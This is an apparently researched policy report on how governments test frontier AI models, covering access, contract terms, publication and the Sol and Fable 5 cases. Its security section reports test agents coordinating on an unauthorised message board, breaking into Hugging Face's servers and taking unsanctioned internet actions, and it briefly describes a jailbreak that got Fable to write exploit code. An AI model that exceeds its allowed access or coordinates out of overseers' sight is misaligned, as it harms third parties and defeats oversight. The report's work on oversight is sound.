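### The case against deeper access

Developers worry most about theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could also use a model with reduced safeguards in a cyberattack. Leaked notes on a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers, and output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design.

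Evaluators who work for several developers may also carry trade secrets between them, even by accident. Anthropic withholds the architecture from METR for this reason. Testing also takes up developers' staff time, because employees have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visitors, often while they are preparing a launch.

One way to address the fear of theft is to bring the testers to the model. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities on site. Developers could share documents in secure rooms like those common in company mergers, where a small team reads confidential records and stays out of decisions that would give its members a conflict of interest.

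A developer can also run calculations on the model's internals for the testers and return the results, so the weights never leave its servers. In one version, testers write their tests on a mock model and the developer then runs them on the real one. But some results would let a tester reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to settle disputes over which requests are safe. The developer might also see the tests and train its next model to pass them.

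Secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer chip, could hide the tests from the developer and the model from the testers. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried them with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems outside commercial use. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* offers a matrix for weighing each kind of access against its security risks.

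The risk of theft is a strong reason not to send an institute copies of the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse on-site work. Employees can leak secrets too, and Casper and colleagues suggest they may be more likely than auditors to take knowledge to competitors, who regularly try to hire them. The trade-secret argument applies less to government institutes than to private evaluators with several clients, though an institute's staff may later join a rival company. A company that plans to spend $1 billion on outside evaluation can afford a $1 million audit, but its engineers' time just before a launch may be harder to spare.

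### Which questions need which assets

Officials should decide what they want to know before they negotiate access:

| Question | Assets needed |
|---|---|
| What can an ordinary user do with the product? | The released product, with all its safeguards on |
| What is the most that the model can do? | A reduced-safeguard model, its tools and its written reasoning; fine-tuning if users or thieves could train it |
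| Can a skilled attacker defeat the safeguards? | Protected and unprotected versions, design documents and classifier scores, then a final test on the whole product |
| How often does the model do something rare and dangerous? | Output probabilities, or a very large number of queries |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Written reasoning, fine-tuning, and activations or weights |
| Did the model memorise the test? | Training information, or questions that nobody has published |
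| Does the company follow its own rules, and does it have riskier models? | Incident records, decision records and interviews with staff |

Much of the government institutes' work is cyber and biological testing, which mostly measures what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. For these tests, institutes should first ask for a model with reduced safeguards and good tools, then for documents on the safeguards and permission to fine-tune. Weights are the most dangerous thing to share, and the methods that use them are the least mature, so an institute with limited bargaining power should probably ask for the other kinds of access first. That order would change if developers began to cite clean test results as evidence that a model isn't hiding anything, because black-box tests are weakest at detecting concealment.

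## What the contract says

An agreement's legal form and terms determine what the developer must do when it would rather not cooperate. An announcement that the developer has signed does not show these obligations.

### Memoranda, contracts and legal duties

Courts usually can't enforce a memorandum of understanding, but one can be binding if its wording clearly shows that the parties meant it to be. A research contract is enforceable and normally covers staff, costs, confidential information and ownership of the results. A legal duty comes from legislation and applies even to developers that never agreed to it.

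| Form | Who is bound | If a developer refuses access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | The signatories, usually only politically | Embarrassment | The 2024 agreements between the US institute and OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Research contract | The signatories, legally | Whatever remedy the contract provides | OpenAI's 2026 agreements with four private evaluators |
| Legal duty | Every developer that the law covers | A fine or an order | The EU's AI Act |

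NIST called its 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, and the spokesperson quoted by Axios used the same term for the updated versions. But NIST described the 2026 arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only as "agreements", so their legal form is uncertain. None of these descriptions mentions a penalty for withholding a model.

A memorandum may not give a government access to a company's models. Japan's AI Safety Institute signed one with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to the institute's summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two sides agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate their models. The summary does not mention giving the institute a model to test, so a minister who counted memoranda would overestimate how many governments have early access.

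EO 14409 is an instruction from the president to his officials, not an agreement. It creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, according to Section 5 of the Federal Register text. A developer whose secrets leaked during a review could not sue under the order and would have to rely on a contract or another law.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers have a legal duty to give the European Commission access to general-purpose models it wants to evaluate, and the Commission can fine those that refuse. The Act mentions access through an API, the connection that lets software use a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft of more detailed rules would add the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the draft partly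 because precise wording reduces the risk of long court battles over what the Commission may demand.

### How much of the text is public

No signed copy of an American testing agreement appears to have become public, whether through an information request or a legislator. The public has only NIST's announcements, which omit who chooses the tests, who can stop a report and how a developer can leave the agreement. Even a leaked copy of a 2024 memorandum would be out of date, because the parties have since renegotiated.

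Britain has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These are voluntary and cover many subjects besides testing, so they settle few of the detailed terms on which AISI receives a particular model.

In the best-documented attempt to obtain any of the American rules, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies on 7 August 2026 for the full text of the framework under EO 14409, the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal authority. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists everything the group requested. The group sued on 1 September, saying the agencies had produced nothing.

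Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) presents one party's allegations, but it usefully distinguishes the benchmark and threshold, which are classified and which the group did not request, from the framework itself, which is not classified. A White House official had acknowledged to Axios in August that the framework was not classified, adding that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The group also alleged that selected AI companies had seen the terms while Congress had not.

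Even if the lawsuit succeeds, it may not produce the testing agreements. The group sent its requests to two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and did not ask for NIST's agreements with developers. Someone would have to request those separately. NIST could legitimately black out trade secrets, but American law requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material. A clause on how much notice a developer must give before leaving the agreement is unlikely to contain a trade secret.

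### Control over the tests and the report

Legislators who can't get the full text can still ask about individual terms. The wordings in the next three tables are invented. "Strong" means the clause gives testers access they can use, even if another wording would be harsher on the developer.

| Term | Strong wording | Weak wording | Question for a legislator to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | "The institute chooses the tests after consulting the developer." | "The parties will agree on a mutually acceptable test plan." | Can the institute run a test that the developer opposes? |
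| Who sees the results | "The institute may give its full results to any agency listed in Annex A." | "The institute will not share results without the developer's consent." | Can another agency see the full results without the developer's permission? |
| Editing and blocking | "The developer has ten working days to propose cuts. The institute decides." | "The institute will publish only text that the developer has approved." | Can the institute publish a finding over the developer's objection? |

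Consulting the developer is sensible because its engineers know which tools the model handles badly, and an institute that ignores them may waste days on a faulty set-up. But a developer with a veto could remove a test it expects to fail. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, described the extreme case at a workshop reported by Princeton CITP, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

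Developers can also influence results by choosing the evaluator. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh note that carmakers and toymakers do not certify their own products, while AI companies either test their own models or pick the firm that does. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each job. An agreement with a government institute avoids part of this problem because the developer can't hire a more lenient government. The developer can still give one government better access than another.

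The Frontier Model Forum wrote that its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". The phrase is reasonable in a report on industry practice, but in a contract it would let the developer decide whether testing happens.

A developer's right to propose cuts should depend on the reason for them. The Canadian institute has argued for "selective disclosure", according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. Evaluators would explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and details of attacks that defeat safeguards. Under that principle, a developer could remove the instructions for an attack but not the fact that it worked.

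Contract terms that limit the developer don't bind the institute's own government. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing, and no limit on developers would have prevented that. Legislators should therefore also ask who inside government can block a report.

### Confidentiality, enforcement and liability

| Term | Strong wording | Weak wording | Question for a legislator to ask |
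|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and intellectual property | "The institute protects information that the developer identifies as a trade secret. The institute owns its tests and results." | "All information that arises under this agreement is confidential and belongs to the developer." | Does the institute own its results? |
| Use in enforcement | "The institute may report evidence of a crime or an urgent danger to the agencies in Annex B. It uses other findings only for testing and repair." | "The parties will use findings for research purposes only." | Can the institute alert an enforcement agency to an urgent danger? |
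| Liability | "The developer will not sue testers, or close their accounts, for good-faith work within the agreed limits." | "Testers must comply with the developer's terms of service." | Are testers who follow the rules safe from a lawsuit? |

EO 14409 calls for "appropriate" requirements, including confidentiality and nondisclosure, but does not define them. The details were still to be negotiated when Trump signed the order, so the law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine them before joining. It also warned that a foreign developer might hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency, because that could raise security concerns in its own country.

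The word "nondisclosure" is ambiguous too. A rule that bars officials from revealing a developer's secrets makes it safer for the developer to share a model. If the rule also bars the developer from discussing the review, the developer could not tell customers or a foreign institute what the government found.

Enforcement is the hardest of these terms to write. The government may learn of an urgent danger and be unable to act if testers can't pass on anything they learn, but letting them pass on everything gives a developer a reason to share less. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials might use their early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

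Developers had grounds for concern by 12 June, ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued the directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable and Mythos worldwide within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy, officials had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. The order's ban on mandatory licensing did not prevent this, because the ban limits only what officials may do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have. CAISI and the export control bureau belong to the same department, so a developer's lawyers would want to know in writing what information the two may share with each other.

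Liability provisions protect testers as well as developers. A company's terms of service normally forbid trying to defeat its safeguards, so a tester who does this could lose access or face a lawsuit. The agreement has to replace those terms during the test.

Some protections depend on laws that can expire. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse created under EO 14409 for reports of software flaws, relies on a 2015 law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy notes that those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and were due to end again on 30 September 2026. At the launch, a senior official acknowledged that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Ropes & Gray adds that a court could later order a company to disclose the flaws it had reported. The clearinghouse is separate from model testing, but testers' reports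 contain similar information, and an agreement can't by itself protect those reports from a subpoena.

### Replies, updates and leaving

| Term | Strong wording | Weak wording | Question for a legislator to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer findings | "Before release, the developer states in writing what it changed in response to each serious finding, or why it changed nothing." | "The developer will consider the institute's feedback." | Must the developer answer serious findings before release? |
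| Notice of changes | "The developer gives five working days' notice before customers receive a version with further training, new tools or weaker safeguards." | "The developer will keep the institute informed of significant developments." | Must the developer announce a changed model before customers get it? |
| Right to withdraw | "Either party may leave on 90 days' notice. Tests in progress continue, and the institute informs the legislature." | "Either party may end this agreement at any time." | Would the legislature learn that a developer had left? |

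A developer with a duty to answer could still release the model unchanged, but it would have to record its reason, and the institute could later compare that reason with what happened. In its public descriptions, NIST mentions only feedback and voluntary improvements, which is closer to the weak wording.

The notice period for leaving should be longer than a typical review, so that a developer that dislikes the early results can't leave before the test ends. A 90-day notice period, for example, would keep the developer in the agreement through the end of a 30-day test.

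A developer may also stay in the agreement but keep one model from the institute, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. This is harder to notice than a formal withdrawal because the company remains on the list of partners. A better clause would require the developer to tell the institute about every model that meets an agreed definition, and to give a reason for each one it doesn't share.

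### Security during the tests

Developers have long worried that testers might leak a model. In the summer of 2026, it became clear that a model can also do damage during a test.

In July, models in internal testing at OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. It had also invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts. According to Protect Democracy, the investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own agents that summer.

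Security failures have occurred in government testing as well as in the companies' own systems. AISI disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 122 test runs. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in August. A security failure can therefore end testers' access even when neither side wants to leave the agreement.

AISI's figures work out at about 16 unsanctioned actions per 100 runs. They don't necessarily mean that 16% of runs went wrong, because one run can contain several such actions. The rate also depends on the tasks and on how closely testers watch. An institute with poor records could report a lower rate than one that logs everything, so officials need several measures:

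| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that began after a successful check of the controls | Whether testers relied on untested limits |
| Unsanctioned actions per 100 runs, grouped by severity | How often the limits or instructions failed |
| Time from the action to the first alert | Whether anyone was watching |
| Time from the alert to shutdown | Whether testers could stop the model |
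| Time from discovery to notifying the developer and anyone affected | Whether others could protect themselves |
| Number of people who could reach the weights or a reduced-safeguard model | How large the risk of a leak was |

On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The Vanguard USA reported that they apply particularly to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which developers often give government testers. Under the practices, organisations should give an agent access only to what its task requires, restrict its connections to an approved list and test the controls before relying on them. They should also plan when to shut a system down and preserve the evidence afterwards.

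Two of the practices would be especially useful as contract terms. Training or testing should start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and independent outsiders should assess the controls. A contract could name the leaders on each side who must approve a restart and set a deadline for their decision. Otherwise a temporary halt can continue indefinitely without anyone formally ending access.

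The practices call for organisations to report incidents and near-misses voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA, and to share details with the public as early as feasible where appropriate. They also refer to any reporting duties organisations already have by law. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The EU Code of Practice sets a shorter deadline for the most serious incidents, giving signatories two days to report one that affects critical infrastructure, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

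"Each party will take reasonable security measures" is a typical weak clause. A strong one might read: "The institute checks the controls before each series of tests. Either party can stop a run, and whoever discovers an incident informs the other within 24 hours." The agreement also has to make one party responsible for each control, because if the developer hosts the model and the institute provides the simulated network, each may assume the other is watching the connection between the model and the network. A legislator could ask whether the agreement names the person who must stop a test.

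Tighter security can make a test underestimate what a model could do for an attacker, because a model that can't reach the internet may perform worse on a realistic hacking task. Testers can reduce the problem by building larger simulated networks, but this takes money and time. Their report should list the restrictions, so that readers know the model might do better without them.

### Terms that already exist

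The American agreements are hard to judge on their own, but some other texts have terms to compare them with. The EU Code of Practice is the most detailed of these. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign, and following the Code is one way to show that they comply with the Act.

| Term | US testing agreements, as NIST describes them | EO 14409 | EU Code of Practice |
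|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The government institute | Government agencies, with the NSA in charge of the classified decision | Outside evaluators that the developer appoints, with exceptions |
| Publication | Not described | Nondisclosure rules that the order doesn't define | For testing after release, a developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days |
| Answers to findings | Voluntary improvements | None required | The developer's report to the regulator covers external evaluations |
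| Protection of testers | Not described | None in the order | No retaliation for good-faith testing after release |
| Incidents | Not described | None in the order | Fixed deadlines for reporting |
| Leaving | Not described | Participation is voluntary | A company can leave the Code but not the AI Act |

The Code's limit on delaying publication is a useful template, since it gives the developer time to fix a fault without giving it a veto. The Code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, for example if publishing would materially increase the danger. But thirty working days is about six weeks, and developers now sometimes release models three weeks apart, so a finding could become public after the company has replaced the model.

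The Code is weaker than an agreement with a government institute on the choice of evaluator, because the developer appoints the outside evaluators itself. Garcia and Siegel Singh object to this practice. The Code's protection against retaliation also may not help someone who tests a model before release, because it is part of the provisions on monitoring models already on the market.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, wrote a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. NIST's descriptions largely omit these subjects. The standard has no legal force, but an evaluator can refuse work that doesn't meet it, and a government could copy its terms into an agreement. Common terms would also help countries that now negotiate separately. The US, the UK and the EU all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI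 Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which issued guidance on best practice for outside evaluators in July. The ten-member network has refocused on the science of testing, but its members could also use it to agree on access terms.

State legislation, such as Illinois's SB 315, is another route, and it can bind a developer that would never have signed a memorandum. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted that a voluntary memorandum lacks penalties. California's SB 1047 would have added them, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. For this kind of testing, state law has the disadvantage that a state can't order the NSA to share a classified benchmark. Legislators can ask the same ten questions about a bill as about an agreement, plus one about the penalty for violating the law.

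### Do voluntary terms fail when they matter most?

Critics of voluntary agreements can argue that a developer is most likely to leave, or to withhold a model, when the tests are most likely to find something serious. Taking part brings a developer some benefits, such as free expertise or a better reputation. The drawbacks are small for an ordinary model but large for one whose test results could delay a valuable launch. A developer that can leave will take part as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

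Suppose a company releases ten models, and each test is worth $10 million to it. Testing nine of the models costs it $2 million each. The tenth is unusually dangerous, and the company expects testing it to cause a delay that would cost $50 million. It shares the nine and withholds the tenth. The government can then report 90% coverage and reassuring results, even though it hasn't tested the most dangerous model.

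There is some evidence that developers behave this way. Few gave the British institute early access in the months after Bletchley. BGR reported that some industry officials pushed for a 14-day access period, which suggests that developers do see time spent on testing as a burden. Mythos 5.1 is the most striking case, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because Anthropic may have been responding to its own government rather than avoiding a British test.

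The risk to its reputation could discourage a developer from leaving, but only if people find out. Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out of the EO 14409 framework to face informal pressure, particularly as their competitors join. Public criticism has worked to some extent before. After the complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google disclosed more about who had tested it. However, the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times, not from a notice required by an agreement.

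Government purchasing could also keep a company in a testing agreement, since a developer that wants public contracts has a reason to keep officials happy. Ropes & Gray points to California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state as an example of how rules for suppliers can shape the wider market. That scheme is only an analogy for testing agreements, and nobody has shown publicly that a developer kept sharing models to win a contract. A purchasing rule would also have little effect on a company that sells mostly to consumers.

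The offer of classified expertise has better support. Government testers know about threats and secret networks that a company can't study alone, and the American agreements allow them to work in classified settings. NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported that the two companies made concrete security improvements after CAISI's work in 2025. The invented example leaves out this benefit, which may grow as models become more dangerous. However, the faults did not threaten a launch, and in one case OpenAI fixed them in a day. The improvements show why a company would welcome help with a repair, but not that it would accept a finding that set it back by months.

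Fear of regulation may be companies' strongest incentive to sign. OpenAI signed its first memorandum with the American government in August 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to state lawmakers with concerns about the bill. On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which TechRepublic read as a dig at the bill. The timing suggests that the bill influenced OpenAI's decision, although the company could have had other reasons to sign.

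By 2026 the threat was more immediate. The directive to Anthropic showed that officials could interrupt a company's business in an afternoon without a new law. Protect Democracy alleges that later that month OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its newest models to approved partners. A developer that saw both events might reasonably conclude that refusing to cooperate was risky.

But if this pressure keeps developers in the scheme, their participation isn't fully voluntary. Nobody has written down what officials may demand, either. Protect Democracy calls the result a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and worries that companies could use political influence to gain favourable treatment. A later administration might also not apply this pressure, or might apply it for purposes unrelated to safety.

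The record since 2024 supports both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements through a change of president, and three more companies joined, so the right to leave has not made the system collapse. But there is no documented case of a developer staying in its agreement after government testers found a danger that would have forced it to give up a major launch. Until there is one, years of cooperation on easier cases are weak evidence of what a developer would do in that situation.

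A legal duty to give access would remove the option of leaving, but companies may then give only what the law specifies and send lawyers to meetings that their engineers used to attend. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent of the president. Even if a law required a government body to test every major model, that body might not be neutral.

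Legislators could also leave testing voluntary but make refusals public. A short law could require each developer to declare, on the day it releases a major model, which government institutes had early access, for how many days, and whether the developer had left any serious finding unanswered. Developers would then have a stronger reason to share their models, and the public would no longer have to depend on a newspaper to learn when one was withheld.

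## What happens to the findings

After testers report a weakness, officials can use five outcome measures to follow what happens to it:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before release | Serious findings fixed before release ÷ all serious findings reported before release | The parties label a difficult fault as minor |
| Days to fix | Median days from report to fix, counting faults that are still open | Someone leaves out the open faults |
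| Fixes retested | Fixes that the testers attacked again ÷ all fixes | Testers repeat only the original attack |
| Releases changed | Releases delayed, restricted or altered because of a finding ÷ all releases tested | The delay had another cause |
| Tests published | Tests with a public report ÷ all completed tests, with the median days from release to report | The institute publishes only reassuring results |

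Suppose testers report five serious faults 30 days before a release. The developer fixes three of them, after 1, 3 and 10 days, and releases the model with the other two still open. The testers retest two of the fixes, and one fails. The developer could truthfully report that it fixed 60% of the faults in a median of three days. If the open faults count as taking longer than 30 days, the median for all five is 10 days. Testers have confirmed a fix for only one of the five faults, or 20%.

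The number of releases changed is the hardest of these to measure, because officials must show that a test finding caused the change. They need the release plan from before the test, the finding, and a written decision that connects the finding to the change in the plan. For example, some of this evidence is missing for two releases from the summer of 2026.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, on 26 June and released it to the public on 9 July. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shown the US government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were about 20. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who the partners were, but Ghaffary and Eastland report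 in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the administration had approved them.

This is good evidence that the government caused the restricted preview, but not that it delayed the public release by 13 days. OpenAI did not say when it would otherwise have released Sol to everyone. It also had its own reasons for a phased release. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete, working attack. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using a model. It also wanted to see whether its new safeguards hindered legitimate users.

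According to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The source said the administration then gave OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

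Nobody has publicly linked the timing to a particular finding. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed the models before release, and that the company had not answered a request for more information. On the day of the release, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, but that statement describes its general practice rather than its response to CAISI. Transformer judged that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay Sol and then approve it.

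Government involvement therefore affected who could use Sol in late June, and official testers examined it before the public release. There is no public evidence that a test result changed the model or its release date. Officials counting releases that were changed because of a finding should record Sol as "unknown". OpenAI could have resolved the question in the system cards it published for the preview and the public release, by listing what it changed between the two and who prompted each change.

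### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. In the weeks before, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

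On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. It said the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A US official confirmed that the department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

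The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

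Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

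Official review played a part in Fable's return. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). His letter to the company said the export control bureau had evaluated the remaining "diversion risks", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). It is less clear how much CAISI's tests mattered. Transformer reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had pressed the commerce department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

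Fable was under an export control that only the government could lift, but no such order applied to Sol. This difference may explain why Lutnick used the word "approve" even though the White House denied a week later that it approves releases.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 13 days between preview and public release | 18 days under export controls |
| Known cause | A government request, along with OpenAI's own caution | A report by Amazon researchers |
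| Official testing | By CAISI during the preview, according to Axios' source | By US testers and AISI before release, and by CAISI during the suspension |
| Change to the product | Unknown | A new classifier |
| Retest of the fix | Unknown | By CAISI, according to Anthropic |

Amazon found a fault in Fable after government testers had already examined the model. The developer fixed it in less than three weeks, CAISI retested the safeguards, and the model stayed off the market in the meantime. Even with that quick response, the case is hard to count as a success for government testing. If the fault was serious, government testers missed it before release or failed to get it fixed. If it was minor, as Anthropic maintained, the government withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users for little benefit.

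Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It still supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

A shared definition of a serious fault might have helped to settle the dispute, and Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

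- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others could discover it.

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these because other models could do the same work. A developer has an interest in low scores, so government testers should score each finding themselves before seeing the company's rating.

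Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to share new safeguards for independent testing. If it keeps this promise, officials will be able to calculate what share of its fixes they have retested.

### How CAISI's reports stopped

CAISI published assessments of AI models until June 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt, in an article that Hindustan Times republished. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing while the administration carried out EO 14409. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

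Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. Others in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In the statement the newspaper quoted, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and praised Cairncross's work.

The accounts of Cairncross's role and motives come from anonymous sources, but the halt is better established. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, says members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and it mentions no reply. If the halt was meant to last only until officials finished the framework, it should have ended in August, but CAISI was still not publishing its research in November.

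### The unpublished framework

The administration did not publish the August framework either, although only its benchmark and thresholds are classified. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's sources said the same companies had not seen the details before the White House meeting on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the text changed after the companies saw the draft. Semafor also noted that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read its terms.

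CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the developers have to release the results of reviews under the framework, or say whether a developer took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House to ask for the text. The group's Tim Harper said the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore still can't check whether officials follow their own rules.

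### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes much more than the American centre does. Its reports cover models' hacking abilities, the strength of their safeguards and their cheating on tests. It also disclosed the unsanctioned actions agents took during its own tests. This disclosure is especially good evidence of openness because it embarrasses AISI as well as the developers.

Nobody outside government can calculate AISI's publication rate, because ministers won't list the models it has tested. If AISI reported on 8 models in a year, that could be 8 of 9 tested or 8 of 30. The published results might also differ systematically from the rest, for example if developers object most strongly to reports that make them look bad. The American centre did the opposite, giving a total of "more than 40" evaluations without the individual results. Outsiders can tell how selective an institute has been only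 if it publishes both a yearly total and its results.

### The case for secrecy

A detailed report on a jailbreak also gives attackers instructions. Fixing the fault in one model doesn't remove the danger, because the same technique may work on a competitor's model or on an older version that customers still use. Testers also have to keep their test questions out of models' training data.

Another argument is that developers will be less candid if they expect testers to publish their mistakes. A company that can refuse access might stop sharing its internal documents or its most troubling models. An institute that publishes one embarrassing report might learn less from its later tests.

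Some evidence suggests that publication in general doesn't drive developers away. OpenAI and Anthropic both described faults that government testers had found in 2025. Three more developers signed agreements with CAISI while it was still publishing. In June 2026 OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, according to Hindustan Times. This evidence doesn't show how a developer would react if the government published a serious fault that the company wanted to keep secret.

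### The case for disclosure

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Buyers can then choose safer cars, and engineers at other companies can learn from the failures. Similar information about AI models would help a hospital choosing one, a bank, or a foreign government without early access.

Publication also makes it easier to check the testers. Outside researchers can point out a badly designed test only if they know how it worked. They can also notice if officials describe a model as safe after their own staff reported otherwise. In an Associated Press story that América TeVé carried in full in Spanish, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that decisions with such large public consequences need to be explained and justified to the public.

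The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to attack methods, test questions and unfixed faults. They are weak reasons to hide that a test took place, because a date alone is of little use to an attacker. They also don't justify withholding the rules of an unclassified framework.

### Publishing the fact of a test

An institute could publish some information at once and hold back the rest until it is safer to release:

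| When | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| On the day the developer releases the model | The public | The fact that a test took place, its dates, the version tested, the level of access and the types of risk examined |
| After a fix, or by a fixed deadline | The public | The general type of each serious fault, its severity score, the developer's response and the result of the retest |
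| When the testers finish their report | Auditors and legislators with security clearance | The full findings, including attack methods |

Waiting until release day to publish the first notice avoids revealing an unannounced product. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that notice could have included the dates of CAISI's tests and whether CAISI had received a model with reduced safeguards. A second notice could have said whether any serious finding led to a change. Together, the notices would have shown the public whether the review had affected the release while revealing almost nothing to attackers.

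If a notice gives only the fact of a test, developers could use it in their advertising. Customers might then assume that the government considers the model safe, even if testers had only two days or found several faults. The notice should always give the length and depth of the test and state that it is not an approval.

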